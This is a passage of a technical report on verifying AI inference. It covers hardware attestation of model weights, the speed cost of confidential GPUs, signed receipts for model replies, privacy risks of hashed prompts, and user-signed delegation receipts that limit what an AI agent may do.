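The same inference server can load many different models, so its measurement alone does not identify the model. The server normally reads the weights from disk after the machine has started, and Tinfoil explains in its documentation that the processor does not measure them.

The solution is to put a hash of the weights in something that the processor does measure. Tinfoil (2026) does this with a tool called Modelwrap, which downloads a fixed version of an open model and computes a Merkle tree, the hash structure that VeriLLM also uses. The root hash goes into a configuration file that the TEE attests at start-up. When the server later reads the weights, a Linux feature called dm-verity checks each piece against the tree, and the TEE rejects weights that do not match. Anyone can download the same version of the model, run Modelwrap and confirm the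 root hash.

For a closed model, Cai and colleagues propose publishing the inference program and keeping the weights private. The program would check that a given model name always matches the same hash. Customers would still depend on the developer to say which weights belong to the name, as they do with the commitments used in mathematical proofs, but the developer could publicly record its claim. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes a project that lets a developer sign a hash of the weights and record the signature in a public log. If another company hosted the model, its customers could compare the attested hash with the one the developer signed.

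If attestation includes the weights, it can cover all four types of integrity that Kind distinguishes. The encrypted connection protects the question and the reply, and the hash identifies the model. The measured software determines the model's settings and whether anything is added to the prompt. Any router in front of the model also needs attesting, since it could otherwise send the question elsewhere. Tinfoil attests both its router and its inference server.

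A customer who checks the report and makes the connection has good evidence that the reply came from that TEE, but has nothing signed to show the shop or a court. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) builds on this chain to provide a signed record of each reply, which the next section covers.

### Three services in operation

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 for requests too demanding for the models on its phones and computers. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the user's device encrypts each request only to machines whose attested measurements match a release in a public transparency log. Apple promises to publish the software image for every release within 90 days of logging it. It also provides tools for running the software on a Mac and releases some of the source code. The machines have no remote login through which staff could reach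 a user's data.

These commitments concern privacy. Apple protects the model files against alteration in the same way as the operating system, but it does not describe a way for users to confirm which model answered. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, found that a device decides in the background whether to use its own model or the cloud, without telling the user. Summarising a text used the cloud, for example, while proofreading did not. (Users can look at a log on the device afterwards.)

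Dittmar and colleagues modified a Mac to send PCC their own questions. Their requests named a model, "instruct_server_v1.base", but they had to repeat some requests and compare the answers to find out whether the model behind that name had changed between December 2025 and early March 2026. The answers stayed the same, even though a new model had been announced in January. They also gave the model an exam with five worked examples, as Apple had in 2024, and it scored lower than Apple had reported. They list several possible reasons, including that Apple might be running a slightly different model from the one it tested. A published hash for each tested model could have settled whether the two were the same.

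In June 2026, Apple began extending PCC to Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says this version uses Intel TDX, NVIDIA's confidential GPUs and Google's Titan security chip, and that Apple devices will trust only software that Apple has approved. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, add that Apple and Google built an open-source version of the software that manages the host machines, so outsiders can inspect that layer too. Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview and update its security guide later in the year.

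Google's own service runs Gemini models for features on devices such as its Pixel phones. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes how the user's device checks a front-end server, and Google's servers then check one another. The front end runs in an AMD TEE, while the model runs on Google's AI chips (TPUs), on a platform that Google considers comparable to a TEE.

An outsider can check much less of this chain. Google compares its servers' measurements with internal reference values and gives a secret key to each server that passes. The user's device then checks that the server has this key. Google publishes hashes of the server programs in a ledger, and the security firm NCC Group has reviewed the system. As of November 2025, however, outside experts could not yet inspect the attestation evidence, which Google planned to allow in a future release. The document does not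 mention a published hash of the Gemini weights.

Of the three, only Tinfoil promises evidence of which model is running. Its documentation says that fixing the weights in the public log prevents anyone from swapping the model. The customer's own software runs the checks.

| Service | What the operator publishes | What an outsider can check | Does it identify the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple PCC | Software images, a log of measurements, some source code | What the logged software does, and that devices insist on it | No, though it protects the model files from alteration |
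| Google Private AI Compute | Hashes of server programs, an audit summary | Whether a program's hash is in the ledger | No |
| Tinfoil | Source code, measurements, a hash of the weights | The hardware report, the software and the weights hash | Yes, for open models |

The difference partly reflects what each service sells. An Apple user asks for a summary and probably has no particular model in mind, while a Tinfoil customer chooses a model by name.

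### The cost in speed

Confidential mode slows a model down because the hardware has to encrypt data moving between chips. The arithmetic itself runs at almost full speed. Published measurements vary widely:

| GPU and model | Conditions | Throughput lost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H100, Llama-3-8B | One request at a time | 15% | Cai and colleagues |
| One H100, Llama-3-8B | 64 requests at once | 3% | Cai and colleagues |
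| One B200, Qwen3-8B | Unmodified software | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| One B200, Qwen2.5-72B | Adapted software, up to 32 requests | Under 1% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Four B200s, MiniMax-M2.7 | Adapted software, long replies | 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s, MiniMax-M2.7 | Adapted software, long replies | 2.8–3.6% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s, MiniMax-M2.7 | Adapted software, 256-token replies | 14% | Asad and Grunseid |

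Most of the large performance losses on a single GPU come from how software uses the chip. Ordinary software copies each new token back to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next one. In confidential mode, the GPU must wait for the encrypted copy to finish. With 64 requests running, this wait cut GPU utilisation from 74% to 57%. An adapted version of the software removes nearly all of the delay by moving the copying to a separate worker.

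In confidential mode, each instruction that the processor sends to the GPU also takes longer, at 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. Asad and Grunseid simulated a model that needed 181 instructions per step. Confidential mode increased the time per step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds, but only from 2.50 to 2.59 milliseconds when they bundled all the instructions into one. They attribute the slowdown to a fixed delay of about 12 microseconds per instruction. That accounts for only about 2.2 of the 3.7 milliseconds added in the unbundled test, so their explanation seems incomplete.

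Asad and Grunseid conclude that a well-configured service loses about 1–3%, which is slightly optimistic because their own tests on eight GPUs showed losses of around 5% with 64 or more simultaneous requests. Both work at Confidential.ai, which may have a commercial interest in a low figure. But they compared the two modes on the same machine with the same software, and their result for busy servers is close to what Cai and colleagues measured on an older chip.

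Confidential mode reduces throughput much more when a provider often switches models on the same GPU. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, swapped several models in and out of one H100 and found that throughput was 45–70% higher without confidential mode, mainly because of the encryption needed to load each model. Asad and Grunseid measured transfers to the GPU at 3.5 gigabytes per second in confidential mode and 51.6 without it. At those speeds, loading a 140-gigabyte model would take 40 seconds instead of about three, although some of their other tests reached about 10 gigabytes per second.

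Even the highest of these overheads is far below that of a zero-knowledge proof. A provider with steady demand for a few models has little reason to reject attestation for being too slow.

### What the customer has to assume

An attestation report is reliable only if the chip is secure, because a design flaw that let the machine's owner alter protected memory would make even a valid report meaningless. Chip makers fix many flaws through firmware updates, and the report includes the firmware version. The customer's software has to check that version as well as the software measurement and reject versions with known flaws, or it could accept a vulnerable machine.

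Users also have to trust the chip maker, because it could certify a signing key that was never inside a genuine chip. This matters most when the chip maker and the provider are the same company. On its own hardware, Apple designs the chip, writes the software and approves each release. It uses an outside observer when it prepares the machines, and Ernst & Young has examined its controls over that process, according to Apple's *Management's Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026). On Google Cloud, Apple requires at least two independent vendors to vouch for any component that could leak user data. Tinfoil's customers rely on NVIDIA and either Intel or AMD, which have no obvious reason to help Tinfoil substitute a cheaper model.

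A matching measurement shows that the machine loaded a particular program, but people mostly review source code. To connect the two, an outsider should be able to compile the published source and get exactly the same program. Dittmar and colleagues note that Apple's builds are not reproducible in this way. Apple's published code checks the signature on one of the tokens that authorise a request, but when the researchers replaced that signature with zeros, the service still accepted the request. Reading the published source is therefore not enough to know what the service does. The missing check did not give strangers access, because an attacker would also have needed a second, valid token.

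Researchers have shown that attackers with physical access can defeat this kind of hardware's protections. Apple includes such attackers in its threat model. It photographs each server's components at high resolution before sealing it, fits a tamper switch, and spreads requests so nobody can steer a particular user to a compromised machine. For PCC on Google Cloud, Apple says it does not rely solely on confidential computing, and it keeps a public record of every machine in the fleet. Google says its own service relies on data-centre security as well as encrypted memory.

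These measures make an attack harder, but users cannot inspect the machine and must trust whoever guards it. The risk of model substitution is greatest when the provider owns the machine. If it extracted a signing key from one chip, it could forge reports for any number of ordinary servers running a cheaper model, and the savings might justify the effort. A provider that rents its machines would need the cloud company's help or a way into its building. Attestation is therefore stronger evidence when a separate company guards the hardware. A public list of approved machines also lets customers reject reports from any other chip.

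Attestation still protects against resellers, remote intruders and staff who never touch the machine. If the model is open, a customer worried about forged reports can also recompute a sample of the replies without relying on the provider's hardware.

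## Signed receipts for a single model reply

A signed receipt ties one request and its reply to a stated model. The customer can show it to a shop, an auditor or a court long after the connection has closed. Its value depends on who signed it and what the signer could see.

One of the most fully specified designs is the Attested Inference Receipt (AIR). Tsyrulnikov, of the company Cyntrisec, published version 02 on 5 July 2026 as an individual Internet-Draft, which the IETF has not endorsed. In AIR, the software that runs the model inside a TEE also writes the receipt and signs it with its own key. A typical receipt is smaller than a kilobyte.

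### What an AIR receipt contains

An AIR receipt has 16 required fields and two optional ones. Tsyrulnikov allows no others, so that nobody can add a field that careless software would accept without understanding it.

| Group | Fields |
|---|---|
| Model | Its name and version, a hash of its files, and (optionally) the method for computing that hash |
| Texts | A hash of the request and a hash of the reply |
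| Machine | A hash of the attestation document, and the software measurements |
| Time and identity | The issuer's name, the time, a unique ID for the receipt, and (optionally) a nonce from the customer |
| Self-reported details | Running time, peak memory, the receipt's number in the session, the policy version, and a "production" or "evaluation" label |

The remaining field identifies the format.

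An honest test system can mark its receipts "evaluation" so that customers' software will reject them for real use. The "production" label is no reason to trust a receipt, because a dishonest service could write it too.

### Checking a receipt

The customer's software checks a receipt in four layers and rejects it at the first failure:

1. Structure: the file has the right format, names the one permitted signature algorithm (Ed25519), and has nothing in the part of the header that the signature does not cover.
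2. Signature: the signature matches the contents under the signer's public key. The software must not interpret any field until this check succeeds.
3. Contents: all the required fields are present and have the right type and length, no field appears twice, and the model hash is not just zeros.
4. Policy: the receipt meets whatever else the customer requires, such as a recent time, the right nonce, a particular model hash, or an ID that the customer has not seen before.

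Passing these layers is not hard for a forger. Anyone can generate a key pair, invent plausible values and sign them, and the result will be a well-formed receipt with a valid signature under that key. Tsyrulnikov calls a pass at this level "AIR-local" and forbids anyone to present it as evidence that the reply came from a TEE. That claim requires further checks:

- Obtain the attestation document, confirm that its hash matches the one in the receipt, and verify it against the hardware maker's certificates.
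- Confirm that the document vouches for the key that signed the receipt.
- Compare every measurement in the receipt with the document, byte for byte.
- Insist on the measurements that identify the software. On Intel TDX some of these are optional, so a receipt could leave them out and still match the document on everything it included.
- Compare the measurements with reference values for acceptable software, and reject a machine that is in debugging mode or has outdated firmware.
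- Require a nonce, or keep a list of receipt IDs, so that nobody can present an old receipt as a new one.

Key binding, the check that a receipt's signing key matches the public key in the attestation document, links the receipt to a TEE, just as the attested key pair links a connection to one. If a provider signed receipts on an ordinary server and attached a genuine TEE's attestation document, the check would fail because the document would contain a different public key.

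How the key gets into the document depends on the hardware. Amazon's Nitro Enclaves have a field where the software can put the key itself. Intel TDX leaves room for only 64 bytes, so the software fills them with a hash of the key and several other values, including a nonce for the session. The customer's software recomputes this hash and compares it with the one in the document.

Tsyrulnikov also describes an attacker who breaks into the software, steals its signing key and pairs it with another machine's attestation document. Key binding reveals that mismatch, but it would not detect an attacker who used the stolen key with the original document, so the scheme still depends on the TEE keeping the key secret.

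Cyntrisec built a demonstration of AIR and tested it on three platforms in February 2026. Its software performs the full set of checks only on Nitro. On the two Google Cloud platforms, the receipt refers to an attestation document made at start-up, while separate evidence covers the signing key. Tsyrulnikov requires the receipt to refer to the same document that covers the key, so those receipts count only as AIR-local. The only machine tested with a GPU was on one of these two platforms, so Cyntrisec has not yet reported a fully checked receipt from the kind of machine that would run a large model.

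### A question, a reply and a receipt

Suppose the shopping app uses a service that issues AIR receipts. The app sends the dishwasher question with a nonce, then saves the request, the reply and the receipt. The recommended dishwasher turns out to be 60 centimetres wide, and the buyer wants to know whether the model named on the app's settings page recommended it.

Tsyrulnikov sorts the 18 fields into three trust classes by what an outsider can compare them with. Four fields (the two text hashes, the nonce and the model hash) are "externally corroborable", meaning someone who already has the right information can confirm them.

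The text hashes are the easiest to confirm. The buyer hashes the saved request and reply and compares the results with the receipt. If they match, the signer cannot plausibly claim that it signed for a different exchange. The app must have saved the exact bytes, including any settings it sent, because even one extra space would change the hash. If the operator's server added instructions before passing the question on, the buyer doesn't have the full request and can't check its hash without the operator's help.

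The buyer's app can tell from the nonce that the receipt is fresh, but the shop cannot, because the shop did not choose the nonce and has only the buyer's word for when the app generated it.

Checking the model hash requires a reference value to compare it with. An expert can compute this value from an open model's files using the method specified in the receipt, but only the developer can supply it for a closed model.

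A matching hash is weaker evidence for the model than for the question and reply, though Tsyrulnikov puts them in the same class. The buyer knows the question and reply first-hand, but not which model ran. A provider could run a small model and copy the large model's published hash into the receipt, and the comparison would still succeed. The match is useful only if the attested software always hashes the files it loads, which someone has to check by reading the code.

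Two more fields, the hash of the attestation document and the software measurements, are "attestation-corroborable". The software inside the TEE writes the measurements into the receipt, so the customer can't treat them as evidence from the hardware without comparing them with the document.

The other 12 fields are self-asserted. One is the model's name, so a receipt could pair a large model's name with the hash of a small model's files, and the buyer would notice only by looking up the hash. Another is the time, which on Nitro comes from the host machine's clock. The draft's sample receipt passes all four layers even though it lists a peak memory use of 0 megabytes, which cannot be right for any working model.

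If every check passes, the buyer has good evidence that a known program in a genuine TEE signed a statement linking this question and reply to a particular set of model files. The statement is true if the program does what its published code suggests.

### Gaps that remain after every check

The attestation usually dates from when the software started, so it might not reveal that an attacker took control of the running program before the model answered. A fresh attestation for each session would shorten the time between attestation and answer, but version 1 of AIR does not provide for one. Registering the receipt in a transparency log would independently record only the date of registration.

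AIR also covers only the CPU. Tsyrulnikov says that nobody should present a receipt as evidence that the GPU was in confidential mode, and that customers who care about this need separate evidence from the GPU. The arrangement Tinfoil describes, in which the measured CPU software checks the GPU, would give them some reassurance.

The model hash identifies files on a disk, but the model the server runs can differ from those files. For example, a server could load 16-bit weights, compress them to 8 bits in memory, and still accurately report the hash of the 16-bit files.

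The two text hashes do not prove that the model produced this reply to this request. The software might hash the request before adding a system prompt, or edit the model's answer before hashing it. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) proposes a partial solution. The TEE first signs a commitment to the inputs, then signs a statement that links the model, the inputs and a fixed system prompt to the output.

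AIR has no separate fields for temperature, the random seed or other sampling settings. Tsyrulnikov is considering them for a later version but warns that they would be self-asserted, because rounding differences generally prevent a customer from recomputing the reply exactly. This seems too pessimistic for open models, because the token test in *DiFR* tolerates small rounding differences. The test needs the seed, which such a receipt would contain. A customer with both the receipt and the test could check whether the named model would have chosen those words, which neither the receipt nor the hardware can show alone.

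### When the provider or an intermediary signs

Other designs don't need a TEE because a company signs the receipt with an ordinary key. They are easier to deploy, but the customer has to consider what the company knew when it signed.

In *AEX*, Guan (2026) proposes adding a signed field to the responses AI services already send. The field contains a hash of the request as the customer sent it and a hash of the response. The signer could be the provider or a gateway, which is a service that passes requests on to providers.

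Gateways often make harmless additions to a request, such as a tracking number, so AEX lets the customer choose which parts of the request the hash covers. The customer can also record that a part was absent. For example, the shopping app could record that it sent no list of tools. If a gateway then added a tool, the provider's hash would not match the app's.

AEX also deals with replies that arrive piece by piece. It hashes each piece and links the hashes in a chain:

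$$\mathrm{chain}_i = \mathrm{SHA\text{-}256}(\mathrm{chain}_{i-1} \,\|\, H_i)$$

$H_i$ is the hash of piece $i$ together with its position, and the symbol $\|$ joins two values end to end. The chain starts from the hash of the request, and the signer signs its final value. Removing, altering or reordering any piece changes that value. The signer can sign the chain at intermediate points too, so the customer can confirm the first part of a reply if the connection breaks.

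If a gateway edits a reply, it signs a record linking the hashes of the old and new versions. If it replaced the recommended dishwasher with a house brand, the records would show that the gateway had changed the reply, but the buyer might never see the original. Guan acknowledges that a signed change may not be reasonable.

AEX does not establish which weights ran or whether the provider added a hidden prompt. The signature covers any model name in the response, but the name remains an unverified claim. In tests with a simulated provider, checking a receipt took a median of at most 1.5 milliseconds. Speeds should be similar with real services, since the work is mostly hashing and signatures. Getting providers to agree to sign receipts is the larger obstacle, because the design is most useful when they sign themselves.

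*Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions* (Chueayen, 2026) describes a receipt for a different event. The format comes from Aqta, which says its service sits between a business's applications and the model providers. The receipt records whether the service let a request through, blocked it, or stopped it because an application seemed to be stuck in a loop. Version 02 of this Internet-Draft dates from August 2026.

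This receipt contains a hash of the request but not of the reply, so the dishwasher buyer could not use it to prove what the model recommended. It must include a model name even when the service blocked the request and no model ran, so the name identifies only the model the request was meant for. Chueayen says explicitly that the receipt does not show that the claimed model ran. The format is better suited to a company that wants to record how it applied a spending limit or another policy.

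Hive, a company whose gateway forwards requests to many models, signs receipts containing the provider's name, the model's name, the timing, and hashes of the prompt and the response. Hive's *Model Receipts* states that the providers do not sign, and that a signed model name "remains an assertion unless separate evidence establishes execution".

On 1 October 2026, Hive sent a short prompt to all 463 models in OpenRouter's catalogue. It reports that 359 answered and that the signatures on their receipts are valid. Another 73 did not accept live requests, and 31 returned no text. The test shows that Hive can sign receipts for many models, but not that any of the 359 replies came from the model requested.

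Hive's description is somewhat unclear about which model its receipts name. Hive says on its page that a receipt captures "which provider and model answered", but later explains that it records the model Hive requested. If OpenRouter substituted another model, the receipt could then name the requested model and still have a valid signature. Hive also calls Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google directly, which avoids OpenRouter, but the customer must still rely on Hive's account of the call.

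### Gateways inside a TEE

A customer can rely less on the gateway's owner if the gateway's software runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE). *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (Wang and Tian, 2026) divides the gateway in two. The owner's ordinary servers handle accounts and forward encrypted data that they cannot read. A program in the TEE decrypts the request, contacts the provider and signs a record of what happened.

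The customer sends this program a contract that lists the permitted providers and models, the order in which to try them, and the prices. Suppose the contract allows model B only if model A times out. The customer's software would accept a record showing that A timed out and B answered, but would reject one showing that the gateway went straight to B, even though B is on the list. The customer can therefore tell a permitted fallback from an unannounced substitution by the gateway.

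The record also contains the charge, in a form that the customer can recompute:

$$\text{charge} = \frac{p_{\text{new}} N_{\text{new}} + p_{\text{stored}} N_{\text{stored}} + p_{\text{out}} N_{\text{out}}}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

$N_{\text{stored}}$ is the number of input tokens that the provider had stored from earlier requests, $N_{\text{new}}$ is the number of other input tokens, and $N_{\text{out}}$ is the number of output tokens. Each $p$ is the price per million tokens of that kind. For example, with 4,000 stored input tokens at €0.50 per million, 6,000 new input tokens at €2, and 500 output tokens at €10, the charge is 1.9 cents.

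The program in the TEE can verify that it connected to, say, OpenAI's server and which model it requested. It cannot verify what ran on that server, and it takes the token counts from the provider. The design therefore protects customers against a dishonest gateway but not a dishonest provider. It added less than half a millisecond to 95% of requests in a controlled test with one request at a time. Wang and Tian also completed 30 live requests on Nitro, but each had only one permitted route, so the live test did not exercise fallbacks.

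Phala offers an attested gateway that issues a receipt for each reply. According to its documentation, an entry in the receipt is only the gateway's assertion that it checked the next machine. For independent evidence, the customer has to retrieve and verify the record of that check, and the available evidence varies by provider. Ordinary client software doesn't do this, so customers need Phala's verifier or its proxy. Phala's older interface returns a signed text containing only the hashes of the request and the reply, so a customer who relies on it alone gets no signed statement about the model.

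The designs therefore protect against different parties:

| Design | Who signs | What the signer sees | Does it cover the reply? | Basis for the model's identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR | Software in the model's TEE | The texts and the model files | Yes | A hash, if the attested code computes it from the loaded files |
| AEX | The provider or a gateway | The texts at its own point in the path | Yes | The signer's word |
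| Chueayen | A policy service | The request and its own decision | No | The signer's word about the destination |
| Hive | A gateway | What it sent and received | Yes | The name that Hive requested |
| Wang and Tian | Gateway software in a TEE | The texts and the provider's server address | Yes | The provider's word |
| Phala | Gateway software in a TEE | The texts and evidence about the next machine | Yes | That evidence, where it exists |

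A customer who trusts the developer but not the resellers needs only the developer's signature, so AEX would be enough if developers adopted it. Until they do, an attested gateway is probably the best option for closed models. A customer who distrusts the provider needs evidence from the machine that ran the model, which most of these receipts don't provide.

### Guessing a prompt from its hash

A receipt that contains only hashes can still reveal what someone asked. Anyone can hash a guess and compare the result with the receipt, even though reversing SHA-256 is impractical. For example, a reply hash that begins with 2cf24dba almost certainly means that the reply was "hello".

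Short questions with few possible variations are the easiest to recover from a request hash. Suppose a health app asks its model "Is this medicine safe in pregnancy?" with the name of one of 5,000 medicines. Someone with the receipt could hash all 5,000 versions in less than a second and learn which medicine the user asked about. They would also need to know the rest of the request, but an app may send the same instructions and settings for every user. Chueayen tells companies to treat the request hash as potentially personal data.

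A salt makes guessing much harder, because a stranger would have to guess a long random value as well as the question. The service joins this value to the request before hashing it, and gives it only to the people who should be able to check the receipt. But the buyer needs the salt to prove anything to the shop, so losing it makes the request hash useless as evidence. Chueayen suggests a related method in which the issuer computes the hash with a secret key. Nobody can then check the hash without the issuer's help, which is a serious disadvantage if the issuer is the other party in a dispute.

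The salt must not appear in the receipt. Tsyrulnikov suggests that the customer's nonce could serve as the salt, but AIR prints the nonce in the receipt, so anyone with a copy can include it in their guesses. AEX has the same weakness because the signer returns the nonce with the hashes. The nonce still makes the same question produce a different hash each time, so an observer can't spot repeated questions by comparing hashes or prepare a table of guesses in advance. It does not protect a single short question from someone who has the receipt.

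Using a receipt can also compromise the customer's privacy. AIR computes one hash for the whole request, so to prove to the shop that they asked for a 45-centimetre dishwasher, the buyer would have to show the entire request, perhaps including their address and earlier messages. Selective disclosure would avoid this: the service could hash each part with its own salt, and the buyer could reveal one part and its salt while keeping the others private. Tsyrulnikov lists separate hashes for the user's question, the system prompt, retrieved documents and tool results as candidates for a future version, though without separate salts.

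A separate hash of the system prompt would also let a customer compare receipts to see whether the prompt had changed since an agreed date, without the provider revealing the text. This works only if the provider uses the same salt each time or no salt at all. Omitting the salt is reasonably safe for a long, unpublished prompt, which outsiders would struggle to guess.

Salting does not prevent someone from linking receipts to one another. Tsyrulnikov notes that each copy of the software signs all its receipts with one key, and that the receipts' times and sequence numbers can help an observer match them to particular activity. A service can use a different key for each customer or replace its keys regularly, but every new key needs its own attestation.

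## Signed records of what a user allowed an agent to do

An inference receipt can help show which model recommended a purchase, but not whether the agent had permission to make it. Users usually give that permission in ordinary language, such as "Check my calendar and buy me a train ticket for up to $200 by Friday." The operator turns the request into instructions for the model and connects the agent to the user's accounts. If the agent then buys a $450 ticket, the user and the operator may disagree about what the user allowed, and the operator keeps the only record.

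*Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) proposes that, before an agent starts, the user sign a precise record of what it may do. The user would then have evidence in a dispute, and an auditor would not have to rely on the logs of the company under investigation. Nelson's company, Authproof, offers a service that implements the protocol. The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft, and version 10 is dated 13 June 2026.

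### From a request to a signed receipt

The protocol works like this:

1. The operator shows the user its instructions for the agent, along with the proposed permissions, prohibitions and time limits.
2. The user reviews these and signs them with a private key, ideally one that cannot leave their phone or computer.
3. The software submits the signed receipt to a transparency log, which adds a trusted timestamp and returns a proof that it contains the receipt.
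4. The agent waits for this proof before it does anything.
5. Before each action, the agent's software compares the action with the receipt, then logs whether it permitted or refused it.

For the train ticket, the receipt might contain:

| Part of the receipt | Content |
|---|---|
| Allowed actions | Read the calendar; write a train booking (limit: $200) |
| Denied actions | Delete anything |
| Boundaries | No writing to the calendar or email; no deleting; no running programs |
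| Time window | Monday 09:00 to Friday 23:59 |
| Operator's instructions | A hash of "Find a train that fits the user's calendar and book it" |
| Model commitment (optional) | A hash that covers the model's name and version |
| Key and signature | The user's |

Each allowed or denied action pairs an operation with a resource. The draft's registry has no operation for buying, so the booking counts here as a write. The agent may do only what is on the allowed list, and the denied list overrides the allowed one. Nelson bans ordinary language from both lists because software cannot reliably determine what "manage my email" permits.

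Boundaries are prohibitions that the operator cannot override with later instructions. They matter most when the allowed list is broad. For example, if the user had allowed the agent to write to anything, a boundary could still protect their email.

The hash of the operator's instructions should reveal any changes made after the user signs. If the operator added "prefer our partner railway", the hash would no longer match and the software would refuse every action. Harmless changes would have the same effect, so an operator that puts today's date in its instructions, as many do, would have to leave the date out of the hashed text.

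### One permitted action and one refused

The software can run up to 15 checks before each action. They cover:

- The receipt itself: whether the user has revoked it, whether the signature is valid, and whether the time window is open.
- The action: whether the receipt allows it, whether a boundary forbids it, and, for a program, whether its capabilities match those the user approved.
- Changes since signing: whether the operator's instructions, the model, the tools, a tool's output or the user's own access rights have changed.
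- The session: whether the agent's recent behaviour looks risky, whether someone is reusing the receipt, and whether the instruction came from a source the user trusts.
- Delegation: whether a receipt for a sub-agent stays within the limits of the original.

Suppose the agent asks on Tuesday to read Thursday's calendar entries. The software confirms that the receipt has not been revoked, its signature is valid and its time window is open. The receipt allows the agent to read the calendar, and no boundary forbids it. The operator's instructions still match their hash, so the software permits the action and logs its decision.

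The agent then finds a cheap train that clashes with a lunch, and asks to delete the lunch from the calendar. The software refuses because the receipt does not list this action. The agent must stop and record the reason, even if the operator instructs it otherwise. It may ask the user for a micro-receipt, a signed permission for that one action.

In version 10, the $200 limit on the purchase fits only in an optional constraints field, which none of the 15 checks reads. A $450 ticket would therefore pass unless a developer added a price check. "By Friday" is also ambiguous. The time window controls when the agent may act, so on Thursday the agent could buy a ticket for a train that leaves next month.

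The check for reuse is also too strict. As written, it refuses a receipt that the software has already seen in the same session, so the agent could read the calendar or buy the ticket, but not both. Elsewhere the draft says the check blocks only simultaneous uses, which is presumably what Nelson intended.

The recommended default boundaries would also block the purchase, because they forbid all writing. The draft's explanation exempts resources on the allowed list, but its algorithm does not. Its sample receipt has the same conflict, because it lets an agent add events to a calendar but includes a boundary that forbids this. A later version could fix all these errors without changing the basic design.

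### What the signature leaves open

The public log is not enough to prove every departure from the operator's stated instructions, although Nelson says it is. The log contains a hash of the instructions the user agreed to, but proving a departure also requires the instructions the agent received, and those come from the operator's systems. A dishonest operator could give the checking software the agreed text and give the model different instructions.

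A related weakness, acknowledged in the draft, is that compromised agent software could get permission for an action and then ignore the receipt's limits. For full protection, the draft requires the agent to run in a TEE, with controls in the core of the operating system that block anything outside the permitted scope. Authproof's prototype does not yet have this protection because it simulates hardware attestation in software. Nelson reports that the prototype passes 1,305 tests in 22 files, covering all 15 checks. These tests show that the code behaves as its developers expect, but not that it would withstand an attack or that the design is sound.

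The railway also needs to know whose key signed the receipt. The checks verify the signature with a public key included in the receipt, and the draft does not explain how to establish that this key belongs to the user. An operator could generate its own key, sign a receipt that grants broad permissions, and present it as the user's. To prevent this, the railway needs a trusted way to link keys to people.

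The optional model commitment is also weaker than it may appear. The operator computes it as

$$c = \text{SHA-256}(\text{name} \,\|\, \text{version} \,\|\, h_{\text{prompt}} \,\|\, h_{\text{settings}} \,\|\, h_{\text{receipt}})$$

where each $h$ is a hash. If the name, system prompt or settings change, the software blocks the agent. If only the version changes, it waits by default for the user to accept the update. But the formula does not include the weights, so it would not reveal a provider that served a cheaper model under the same name and version number. A separate optional measurement for TEEs does include a hash of the model.

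The formula is also circular, because the commitment includes a hash of the receipt and the receipt includes the commitment. A developer would have to leave the commitment out when hashing the receipt, but the draft omits this step.

### Passing on permission and taking it back

An agent may hand part of its task to another agent. In Nelson's protocol, the new agent gets a sub-receipt that must allow strictly less than the original:

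$$S_{\text{child}} \subsetneq S_{\text{parent}}$$

A receipt records the actions a user allows an agent to take. The agent can use a sub-receipt to pass some of those permissions to another agent, but not all of them. For example, a train agent allowed to read the calendar and book trains could let a calendar agent read the calendar, but not do both. The sub-receipt must keep every denied action from the original, and its time window must fit inside the original window. By default, permission can pass through at most three levels of agents before the user has to sign again.

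These rules limit the kinds of action each sub-agent can take, but not the total that sub-agents can spend together. The train agent could give two sub-agents permission to book trains, each with a $200 limit. Both sub-receipts would allow less than the original, yet the sub-agents could spend $400 between them.

The rules for signing sub-receipts need more work. The delegating agent is supposed to sign a statement linking the sub-receipt to the original, but the algorithm checks this signature only if it is present. Read literally, the algorithm would accept a sub-receipt from anyone who named a genuine original and stayed within the original's limits. When the signature is present, the algorithm verifies it with the public key in the original receipt, but if that receipt came directly from the user, the key is the user's and not the delegating agent's.

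To revoke a receipt, the user signs a revocation record and adds it to the log. The operator can also revoke receipts issued under its instructions. A purchase the agent completed before the revocation remains valid. If the revocation arrives during an action, the software lets a harmless read finish but stops anything that could have lasting effects.

Revocation does not always take effect immediately. Nelson recommends that software check for new revocations every 60 seconds, but if software relies on a stored copy of the revocation list, that copy may by default be up to an hour old. The agent could still buy the ticket during that hour. A user can mark an important receipt so that software must check online.

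To stop every agent, a user must also ask for the revocation to cover sub-receipts, which otherwise remain valid. The user must sign the revocation with the same key as the receipt, so someone who has lost the phone holding that key may need the operator's help.

### Who signs, and for what

Many agents already reach users' accounts through OAuth, a standard that lets a user give an app limited access to an account without sharing the password. The user typically approves the permissions on the account provider's own page, and the provider gives the app a token that works only for those permissions. The calendar's provider has its own record of the grant and can refuse anything outside it, so Nelson's objection that the operator controls the grant is only partly right. But the record would show only that the app could read the calendar, not that the user wanted one train ticket.

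Newer schemes extend this kind of delegation to chains of agents. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, discuss a scheme by Prakash that links each agent's token to the previous one. Verification reportedly took less than a millisecond. But they point out that delegating a general power does not establish that a particular request is allowed, since that may depend on the resource, the time and the circumstances.

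In AP2, the payment protocol from the dishwasher example, a user can give general permission through an Intent Mandate, which works much like a delegation receipt. A Cart Mandate covers one exact purchase, so it leaves much less room for misunderstanding, but the user has to be present.

Schrock (2026), in *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions*, applies exact approval to organisations. Version 00 of this individual Internet-Draft, from June 2026, uses the example of an agent that wants to send a $2.4 million bank transfer:

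1. The software hashes the full details of the transfer, including the amount and the recipient.
2. It sends each approver a request containing this hash, the company's approval policy, a nonce and an expiry time 15 minutes away.
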